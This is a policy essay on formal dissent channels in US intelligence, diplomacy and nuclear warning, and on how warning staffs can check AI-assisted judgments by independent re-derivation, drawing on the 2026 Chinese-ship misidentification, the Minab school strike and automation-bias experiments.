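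Artner and colleagues, summarizing other research, likewise report that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people reexamine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their preferred explanation. A group may feel it has dealt with the objections once someone has read them out. However, these were laboratory groups, and original thinking does not guarantee a correct warning.

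Israel has the best-known permanent unit for this work. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the long-range aircraft and missiles to deter Israeli air strikes. After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to challenge its own assessments. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

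Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence research, described the devil's advocate unit in 2007. It used experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and its papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. The officers also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. This design addressed several usual weaknesses of devil's advocacy, such as low status and a lack of access to leaders.

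Israeli military intelligence's devil's advocate unit, set up after the surprise attack of 1973, did not prevent another surprise when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit had sent several papers in the preceding weeks questioning the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. Senior officers kept to that view. Public accounts are incomplete, and none appears to show that the unit predicted the date or form of the attack.

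The warnings suggest that the unit was doing its job, but measuring how good its judgment was would require a count of all its papers, including those that warned of events that never happened. Senior officers faced a similar difficulty, because a unit that has to disagree will do so even in quiet months, and they needed some way to tell a routine objection from one the writer believed. The head of the unit could state a probability with each paper and say whether the paper was a personal judgment or an assigned argument.

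### An AI that argues against an attack

A human devil's advocate is too slow to help once a missile is in flight, but software might be fast enough. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that could generate arguments that no attack is happening, even when officials are overwhelmed by fear of one. Developers would train it on past false alarms and early-warning failures, and it would assess an alert from several perspectives, not just a technical one. It would be meant to help leaders exercise restraint, whereas most military AI is meant to increase speed.

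Such a program could run on every alert, without the pressure an officer may feel to please a superior. Within seconds, it might flag that a radar should have detected the missiles by now, or that the pattern resembles the 1979 test data. This would be quicker than waiting for an officer to remember a similar case.

The value of required alternative analysis depends on whether the case against an attack is weaker when the attack is real. If the case is equally convincing every time, a commander learns nothing from it. In the earlier example, two independent sensors confirmed a warning, which then had a 91 percent chance of being real. If the analysis produced a strong case in 90 percent of false alarms but only 10 percent of real attacks, a strong case would lower that chance to about 53 percent, and a weak one would raise it to about 99 percent.

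A fall from 91 to 53 percent could be enough to stop a launch on a false warning. But in this example the software would also produce a strong case against one real attack in ten. No one could measure that rate directly, because no nuclear missile attack has ever occurred. Developers would have to rely on simulated attacks and a few known false alarms. An adversary who learned how the program worked might try to disguise a real attack as one of those false alarms.

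Crews may come to dismiss the program routinely. If it objected to every launch that the Missile Warning Center handles, its objections would soon be like pop-up windows that people close without reading. Nemeth's results add to this concern, since everyone would know that the software was built to disagree.

Designers could reduce the risk by having the program show only specific objections that someone could check, such as "the Alaska radar is working and shows no track". They could also give it data that did not come through the main warning software. Commanders could record how often officers followed up an objection and what they found. No published test appears to have examined whether such a program would change officers' decisions. Until one does, using the program to suggest checks would be safer than using it to give a verdict.

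### The 2025 and 2026 cuts at ODNI

The official duties described above all belong to ODNI. Its staff fell from nearly 2,000 in February 2025 to about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, planned to reduce it to about 1,300.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization describes the office as bloated and politicized. It announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which produced long-range forecasts, and the External Research Council, whose members it called partisan political appointees. Gabbard's team said that a draft forecast had violated the analytic standards and promoted a political agenda. The team thus cited standards meant to protect unwelcome analysis as a reason for closing a group that produced it. Without the draft, outsiders cannot judge whether the criticism was fair.

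The reorganization also reduced the role of the center that dealt with the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. ODNI called the center redundant because the National Intelligence Council, the senior body that writes assessments for all the agencies, already followed the subject. In 2026 the council, whose work ODNI had cited to justify that reduction, lost much of its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that about 20 people left or were removed, including the senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia and China.

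Curlee and Feinberg report that Bill Pulte, who became acting director in June 2026, also fired the head of the Office of Mission Integration. That official appears to be the one Directive 203 puts in charge of reviewing analysis across the agencies, and the one the ombuds reports to. They also report that a year earlier Gabbard removed the council's acting chair after he refused to "rethink" an assessment about a Venezuelan gang that undercut the administration's case in court. An analyst who saw that happen might reasonably hesitate to write down an unwelcome alternative.

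By late July, ODNI had little more than half the staff it had in January 2025. On July 28 Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals and a 30 percent reduction, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. Many who left returned to the CIA and other agencies that had lent them to ODNI, so the government kept some of their expertise. Supporters of the cuts, and some former intelligence officials, argue that ODNI had grown far beyond what Congress intended.

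Jay Clayton, who became director in August, has begun to reverse some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he wants ODNI to return to its "traditional" functions. In November he was asking some former staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which cites NBC News.

Public sources do not seem to show whether the people responsible for alternative analysis, product reviews and analysts' complaints kept their posts. Sections 1017, 1019 and 1020 were still law after Congress last amended the act in December 2025. But a director could comply with the wording of each section by naming one person, even if that person had no staff and nobody senior remained on the National Intelligence Council to write the alternative analysis.

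## Do formal dissent channels change decisions?

In publicly known cases, formal dissent channels have rarely stopped or reversed a decision. They have been better at getting an objection to senior officials and leaving a record of it. Most also take weeks or months, so a warning center could copy only parts of them.

### Four routes for a dissenter

| Route | Who receives the dissent | Usual speed | What protects the dissenter |
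|---|---|---|---|
| Private message to leaders | A few senior officials | Weeks to months for a reply | Confidentiality and a ban on reprisals |
| Dissent printed in the assessment | Everyone who reads the assessment | Same time as the assessment | An agency usually signs it, not a person |
| Complaint to an ombuds or inspector general | An investigator outside the chain of command | Months to years | Whistleblower laws |
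| Authority to stop an action | Whoever is about to act | Immediate | Orders that grant the authority |

Nuclear forces already use the last of these. A crew in one Minuteman launch center can send a command that delays a launch started by another crew in the squadron. Under a rule imposed after the 1980 false alarms, no warning goes out until the NORAD commander releases it, which gives the commander a similar power. But the power to stop an alert is risky in a warning center, because one mistaken officer could hold back a real one.

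### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its dissent channel in 1971, after its diplomats protested over the Vietnam War. More than 50 of them had signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. President Nixon telephoned a senior official to demand that he fire them, but the official did not, according to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The channel's first instructions did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. In December 1971, after the chair of a staff association objected, Secretary of State William Rogers made one office responsible for handling the messages, according to the National Archives' *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (2017).

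The most detailed public rules are in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998):

- Any US citizen employee can write, but contractors cannot. The subject has to be a substantive question of foreign policy that the employee could not raise fully and in time through normal channels.
- Nobody has to approve the message. An ambassador must send it promptly even if he or she disagrees with it.
- The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house policy office, immediately gives copies to the secretary and four other officials. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally replies in substance within 30 to 60.
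- Supervisors may not mention the dissent negatively in a performance evaluation. Officials who retaliate or reveal the author's name face discipline, and the inspector general investigates.

The department's retired files hold 404 dissent messages. Berndt and Holzer calculate that employees sent an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) complained that by then the year's dissenters could be counted on one hand.

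A low number of dissent messages is hard to interpret. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, the dissent channel received only five messages in one year of the early 1980s, and many officers said they were afraid to use it. Alfred Atherton, then head of the Foreign Service, replied that the decline might be a sign of success.

The fear had some basis. In February 1971 the department promised that officers could dissent without penalty. Two months later Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, endorsed his staff's protest against US silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army. The department recalled him, and his career suffered for it, according to the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union.

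### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government. In 2017, nearly 1,000 employees reportedly signed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) that neither message appears to have changed administration policy. The United States struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017, but under a different president and after a chemical attack, so the 2016 message probably had little influence on that decision.

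The travel-ban message also showed how weak the channel's protection can be. Signers had passed the draft around electronically, and it leaked. The White House press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go".

The July 2021 message from Kabul is closer to a warning. On July 13, 23 embassy staff wrote that the Afghan government could fall soon after US troops left at the end of August, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. Kabul fell 23 working days later, on August 15, so a reply on the channel's normal schedule would have come too late. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that he had read and answered the message, and Berndt and Holzer quote him as saying that he factored such dissent into his thinking and actions. Blinken also said the staff had not predicted a collapse before the withdrawal was complete.

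The day after the message, the government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with US forces, but officials were already planning them. The message reached senior officials in time and may have added some urgency, but nobody has shown that it changed the plan. In 2023 a House committee subpoenaed the message, and members eventually read a copy without the signers' names. The channel had preserved a record, though anyone who uses it now knows that Congress may ask for their message.

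### A dissent printed in the Iraq estimate

A dissent printed in an assessment reaches readers at the same time as the main conclusion. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) objected in the same document that the evidence did not make a compelling case.

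Much of the dispute was about aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR agreed with Energy Department engineers that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought they were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear program. INR was right about this, but like the other agencies, it had wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

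INR put its general objection near the front of the estimate. Its view that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, dozens of pages from the passage it disputed. In July 2003 a White House official said that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. An unclassified version, published days before Congress voted to authorize the war, said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, without naming them or mentioning INR's broader objection.

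Placing the dissents more prominently might not have changed the decision. National Journal reported in 2006 that a one-page summary for Bush included the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. So he probably knew about one of the most important disagreements and went ahead. But because the objections were printed, a Senate inquiry could later trace which agency had doubted which claim, and why.

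### Complaints about US Central Command

In 2015 analysts at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that senior intelligence officers had altered reports to make the campaign against the Islamic State group look more successful. The Daily Beast reported that two analysts had submitted the written complaint and that more than 50 supported it.

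The inspector general published his findings about a year and a half later, in early 2017. He did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that officers had falsified intelligence, and he found no systematic effort to distort it. But he found that poor communication and unclear guidance had led many analysts to believe their leaders wanted a rosier picture, and he recommended changes in management.

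A task force of House Republicans had been harsher in August 2016. It found that the command's reports were consistently more positive than events or other agencies' analysis justified. It also cited an official survey in which about 40 percent of the command's analysts who responded said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because reports can become too optimistic without anyone falsifying them. This can happen if an editor demands more evidence for bad news than for good. A warning supervisor could similarly bias assessments toward the computer's by asking for a second look only when a crew doubts it. An inspector general can detect this kind of bias by comparing drafts with final reports, but the investigation will finish long after the decisions were made.

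### Technical dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US civilian reactors, has a differing professional opinion program for technical disputes. An employee submits a written objection, and a manager appoints a small panel to study it. The employee can suggest one of the members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

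POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by a government watchdog group, distinguishes channels that only tell leaders about a dissent from those that try to resolve it. The NRC's channel is of the second kind, which exists mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical. The State Department's rules require a reply to the dissent but don't require anyone to investigate who is right.

The NRC program's results are mixed. In 2013 a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved it could survive an earthquake on a newly found fault. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. In 1991 an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began raising concerns about cracked steam generator tubes. Almost ten years later, in 2001, a group of the commission's outside advisers found that some of his concerns had merit, and the staff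 added them to its research plans.

The NRC's non-concurrence process is a more useful model for warning centers. An employee who disagrees with a draft writes down the reasons, which go with the draft to the official who signs it. The State Department has a similar rule for policy papers. If offices cannot settle a dispute, the office proposing the action must give the decision-maker the dissenting office's memo along with its own.

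### The channels in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 more than 700 officials signed a message urging Secretary of State Marco Rubio not to dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID), as The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported, but the administration dismantled it. AFSA (2025) gave the message's writers an award and credited them with prompting inquiries from Congress. One of the writers described the effort as apparently fruitless, and another said Rubio had publicly denied the message existed.

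The channel still exists, at least formally. Current State Department rules on public statements exempt messages sent through it from review. The State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), a chapter of its manual, replaces the entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, which monitors the channel, with a note that they are under review. Most other entries in the chapter carry the same note, so this is weak evidence of a plan to close the channel.

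Pressure on the people who might use it is better documented. The department added a "fidelity" category to diplomats' evaluations, and 77 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey called it a major or moderate concern (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some diplomats described pressure to make their reporting fit Washington's political views and said unwelcome news went unreported. Of 6,400 members, 1,061 chose to respond to the survey, and the union cautions that their responses may not represent the whole Foreign Service.

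Complaint routes have weakened too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's and the State Department's. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that there would be no more anonymous complaints. A junior member of a warning crew who suspects a commander of slanting reports now takes a greater risk by complaining, though supporters of the change argue that baseless complaints had stalled careers. At the NRC, a May 2025 executive order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, which leaves less time for a panel to study an objection.

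U.S. intelligence agencies still print dissents in their assessments. These dissents inform leaders but also give them a choice of answers. In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, and recorded that FBI analysts partly disagreed. Senior officials preferred the FBI's view.

### Do channels absorb dissent?

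Critics say that formal dissent channels let an organization feel open-minded without changing anything. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the classic case in 1968. He argued that George Ball, a senior official who opposed the Vietnam War, had become the government's regular in-house doubter. Ball's colleagues heard him out, felt that they had considered the other side, and escalated the war. The State Department's first instructions for its Dissent Channel, issued in 1971, lend this charge some support because they emphasized keeping dissent inside the department.

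The best counterexample is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which the Congressional Research Service says is credited with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. Berndt and Holzer argue that messages have also prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. One is a State Department historian and the other used to oversee the channel. They know far more about it than outsiders do, but they have reasons to defend it, and most of the recent files are still classified.

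The public record probably makes the channel look less effective than it is, because people are more likely to leak a message that leaders rejected than one that quietly changed a decision. The department could settle some of the argument by publishing how many messages it receives each year, how many get a reply on time and how many lead to a review.

An objection seems clearly more likely to change a decision when the decision is still open and somebody has to resolve the disagreement. Diplomats who opposed the travel ban or the closure of USAID were objecting to policies their leaders had just chosen, whereas a radar crew that sees no missile is disputing a fact, which everyone in the chain of command should want to get right.

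### A minority report that fits into minutes

A warning center could combine the NRC's rule that an objection accompanies the document with separate ratings by each officer. When an alert arrives, each officer would press a key for "high", "low", "cannot tell" or "cannot check", and choose a reason from a short list. Software would hide the ratings until everyone had answered or 15 seconds had passed. The main assessment would then go out with any split attached, as in this invented example:

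| Post | Confidence that missiles are in flight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite crew | High | Clear heat signatures, sensor working |
| Radar crew | Low | Missiles should be in view, radar working, no track |
| Missile Warning Center | Cannot check | Combined display only |
| NORAD director | Cannot tell | Calling a second radar site |

The message might begin "Possible attack, disputed by radar". The Pentagon officer running the conference call would have to read out the dispute together with the assessment. Anyone shortening the message for the president would have to keep the dispute in, whereas the public version of the Iraq estimate left out INR's objection.

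The split would qualify the warning without blocking it. A separate power to stop a message could cover a few cases that an officer can verify, such as test data on a live line. Giving every officer a general veto would make a false alarm less likely to reach the president, but any officer could then suppress a real warning.

### Delay, confusion and pressure to conform

**Delay** is the easiest objection to answer. The message would go out at the deadline even if some ratings were missing, and would list those posts as "no answer". Late ratings would follow as updates. A fifteen-second wait is acceptable in an ICBM attack. It matters more when a submarine's missiles leave at most a few minutes for everything, and commanders might then choose to send the first alert at once and the ratings immediately afterward.

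Confusion is a more serious problem. A president who hears four ratings might freeze or seize on the one that fits an existing belief. The message therefore needs one main assessment, and any dissent should come with a reason that someone can check. Leaders should also practice with disputed warnings so that their first one doesn't come in a real crisis.

Too many splits would also teach people to ignore them. If each of four officers independently rated 5 percent of genuine launches "low" by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken "low" per launch would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Across the 7,700 missile events of one recent commander's tenure, that would produce more than 1,400 false splits. Even at 1 percent per officer, there would be about 300. Crews could record ratings for every event as practice, but forward a split to national leaders only when the event might lead to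 a threat assessment conference.

Hiding the ratings at first is meant to reduce **pressure to conform**. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did so much less when they could write their answers privately. Crew members at Buckley repeat a launch call in unison, so they would need to enter their ratings before anyone spoke.

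Secrecy at the console does not completely remove the pressure. In a crew of three, everyone will guess who entered "low", and an officer may fear being remembered as the person who doubted a real attack. Commanders could adopt the Dissent Channel's rule against penalizing dissent in evaluations. They would still need to use the records for training, because an officer who always enters "low" is no more informative than one who never does. Instructors could review patterns over many exercises without passing individual ratings to promotion boards.

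### Challenging an AI without seeing its evidence

An officer can sometimes challenge an AI's conclusion without seeing what produced it, but only with other evidence. The radar crew in the example can object without knowing why the software reported missiles, because the crew's own working radar shows none. An officer might also know that the software often mistakes a certain kind of rocket test for an attack. Without such evidence, the officer can say only that the conclusion seems odd, and a busy commander will probably discount the objection.

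The Iraq case shows how access to source documents can strengthen a dissent. When INR called the African uranium reports dubious, it had not seen the documents behind them. The documents reached Washington about two weeks after the estimate came out. An INR analyst quickly became suspicious of them and noted that one bore a strange-looking embassy stamp. They turned out to be forgeries. INR's doubts were already reasonable, but the documents gave the analyst evidence that others could examine.

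A warning officer would need the equivalent for an AI's output: the original sensor readings, their times, whether the sensors were working, and which sources the software had combined. Some of this may be secret even from the crew, since sensor operators often lack clearance for the intelligence reports that a combined system would use. Some models also cannot produce a reliable explanation of their scores.

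"Cannot check" is useful in that situation because "low" would imply that the officer has reason to think the AI is wrong, and "high" would imply that the officer has confirmed something. If three of four posts enter "cannot check", the president learns that the warning rests on one source, which three ordinary confirmations would have hidden. Commanders may dislike forwarding that rating, and software suppliers will dislike it even more. But if crews used it often in exercises, program managers would learn exactly which evidence the crews need to see.

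## Does redoing the machine's key judgments catch its errors?

According to an American intelligence report in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on September 18 in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

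The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached the false conclusion, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officers who received it apparently assumed from the familiar format that the usual work had gone into it.

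Much about the case remains unknown. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is unclear how officials discovered the error, so they may have followed a procedure or been lucky. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before.

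Redoing the chatbot's judgment could probably have caught this error much earlier. A second analyst who read the manifest and the intercepts without seeing the chatbot's answer would have had little reason to invent the same cargo. But redoing a judgment cannot correct errors in the evidence, and nobody appears to have measured how well it works in intelligence or nuclear warning.

### What counts as re-derivation

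To re-derive a key judgment, a person must not have seen the machine's conclusion and must be able to read the original evidence, including items the machine left out. Several common checks look similar but are weaker:

| Check | What the checker would do in the ship case | What the checker could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the output | Read the finished report and sign it | Any error that sounds plausible |
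| Reading an explanation | Read the chatbot's reasons for its conclusion | Reasons that are convincing but false |
| Checking cited sources | Open the manifest and confirm that it matches the report | Evidence the chatbot left out, or a wrong inference from a correct quotation |
| Re-derivation | Read the manifest and intercepts, then write down what the ship is carrying | Errors in the manifest or intercepts |

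Checking sources is much faster than re-derivation and would expose an invented document. It may have been enough in the ship case. But the checker starts with the machine's conclusion and looks for support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of a machine's output can increase misplaced trust, while designs that make people verify the output independently work best.

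A warning staff could carry out re-derivation in five steps:

1. A supervisor withholds the machine's answer and asks a neutral question. "What is this ship carrying?" gives nothing away, but "Is this ship carrying nuclear components?" does.
2. A qualified person who has not seen the answer gets the original evidence, with the date of each item, and can search for more. The analyst who questioned the chatbot could not do this job.
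3. That person records a judgment, a level of confidence and the evidence that mattered most.
4. The supervisor compares the two answers.
5. If they differ, the supervisor settles the matter by a rule written beforehand.

The last step needs the most thought. For the ship, a sensible rule would be to postpone boarding while a third person examined the disputed items. The Navy could keep following the ship, so a delay would do little harm, whereas boarding it by mistake could start a conflict. If missiles were in flight, however, the assessment would have to go forward marked as disputed.

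Schuler writes that CNN found US military and intelligence organizations using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. In September 2026, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspector general investigations of the ship case and the Minab school strike. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they argue that strong standards should ensure that no distributed intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No procedure can guarantee that. A requirement to re-derive any judgment that could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed state would be narrower but easier to enforce.

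A rule would also help against ordinary carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what is behind it.

### Minab and the problem of old evidence

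On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Several reports indicate that the United States was probably responsible. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

The best-established cause is outdated data. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, but images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an intelligence analyst used a digital tool to record the change, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described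 in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Accounts conflict on AI's role in the Iran school strike. In March, former military officials and other sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon inquiry had blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, had recommended the site. By late October, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry and AI's role was still unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

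These accounts may be compatible. The database was wrong before any software used it, and officers could then have trusted the software's recommendation because they assumed its data was current. But on the public evidence, Minab is mainly a case of people and software relying on the same outdated information.

This case shows a limit of re-derivation. An analyst working independently with the same old images would probably also have called the school a military building. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Without comparing new satellite photos with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt what they saw. Re-derivation would have helped only if the analyst had noticed the images' dates and asked for a newer one.

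Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. A fresh 30-minute review of each would have taken 500 hours, or about 42 analysts working one 12-hour shift. That is a lot of people for a modern targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven let a US Army unit of 20 match the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. But adding 42 analysts to that unit would have brought it to 62 people, still only about 3 percent of the earlier cell's size.

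Palantir, the company that makes Maven, has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to Keating. This is a good use of software, which can compare dates and search public records quickly. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so an automated search might have found it too. However, the system is checking its own recommendation, so this is not re-derivation.

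Strategic warning staffs could make the same kind of mistake. If an adversary has moved its warheads to a new storage site, analysts working from an old list will watch the wrong buildings, whether or not they use AI. In tactical warning, the sensor data are only seconds old, and false signals or stray test data are a bigger concern than outdated information.

### Does it matter who sees the answer first?

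Experiments support the idea behind withholding the machine's answer, though none tested missile warning crews. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator, as in the experiment with two-person crews. Half had an automated aid, and the rest had only the gauges.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students without the aid responded correctly to those events 97 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students who had it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed them about 65 percent of the time.

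Students working directly from the evidence noticed things that students with a machine's help missed. This resembles the argument for redoing the machine's judgments, but the students had an easy task and perfect gauges, while a missile warning crew has better training and much worse evidence.

Medical images are a closer match for ambiguous satellite pictures. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made 12 of them wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

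Experience helped, but even expert radiologists did much worse when shown a wrong suggestion. This is worrying for warning centers with many junior crew members. But the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from their answers. An officer assessing a nuclear attack might look harder, but would also be under far more stress.

In two related experiments, people decided before they received advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they told participants that its source was well tested.

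In a study of 9,000 people, those with the least AI background tended slightly to distrust the AI. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people with the most. A brief introduction to AI could therefore make a crew more trusting without making it much better at spotting errors. The evidence about experts is thin, though, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

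Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group. When rounds with correct advice are included, the shares of switches to a wrong answer were 3.9 and 9.0 percent.

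Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source was well tested, and it made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. This is roughly how a warning officer should behave. Military training may be the reason, but the study cannot establish that, because the cadets also did better in the practice rounds than the public, knew more about AI, and took part three years later. The cadets were students, not serving officers.

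In both groups, participants were counted as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that people distrust machines far more than they overtrust them, because it appears to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had no reason to change anything. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to all of their easier rounds with AI advice, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 percent of those rounds, would give about 519.

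The cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a warning center either. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas warning software would usually be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. A crew that has seen the software identify thousands of launches correctly may be less alert than a cadet who has received advice for ten rounds.

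All participants in these two studies gave their own answer first, so the studies cannot show whether answering first helps. *To Trust or to Think* tested this more directly with 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, though people liked the most effective designs least.

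The most useful result for warning centers comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Some recorded a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, while others saw the findings from the start. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

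Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, so a warning staff should not let the person who re-derived a judgment decide whether the machine was wrong. Disagreements should go to someone else automatically, since those involved may not ask for a review.

### Redo everything, the key judgments or a sample?

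Staff could redo every AI-assisted judgment, only the key judgments, or a random sample. No published study appears to compare these options, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a strategic warning staff makes 10,000 AI-assisted judgments a year, of which 500 are key judgments. The AI is wrong on 4 percent of the key judgments and 4 percent of the rest. Redoing a judgment takes two hours and exposes 80 percent of the errors in the judgments redone.

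| What the staff redoes | Labor per year | Delay before release | Errors found | Errors found in key judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 hours | Two hours for every judgment | 320 of 400 | 16 of 20 |
| Key judgments only | 1,000 hours | Two hours for each key judgment | 16 of 400 | 16 of 20 |
| A random 5 percent, after release | 1,000 hours | None | 16 of 400 | About 1 of 20 |

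Redoing everything would take about 11 full-time analysts and cancel much of the labor the AI saved. Redoing only the key judgments would take about half of one analyst's time and would find just as many of the errors that matter most. The random sample would take the same amount of time as redoing the key judgments but would probably find only one of those errors, and only after the report had gone out.

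The second option depends on recognizing key judgments in advance. A workable test is whether a conclusion would lead someone to move forces, raise an alert level or brief the president. The judgment about the ship's cargo would have easily met that test. Small AI judgments that support bigger ones, such as the translation of a single word in an intercept, are harder to recognize. An analyst re-deriving the bigger judgment would catch a mistranslation only by going back to the original language.

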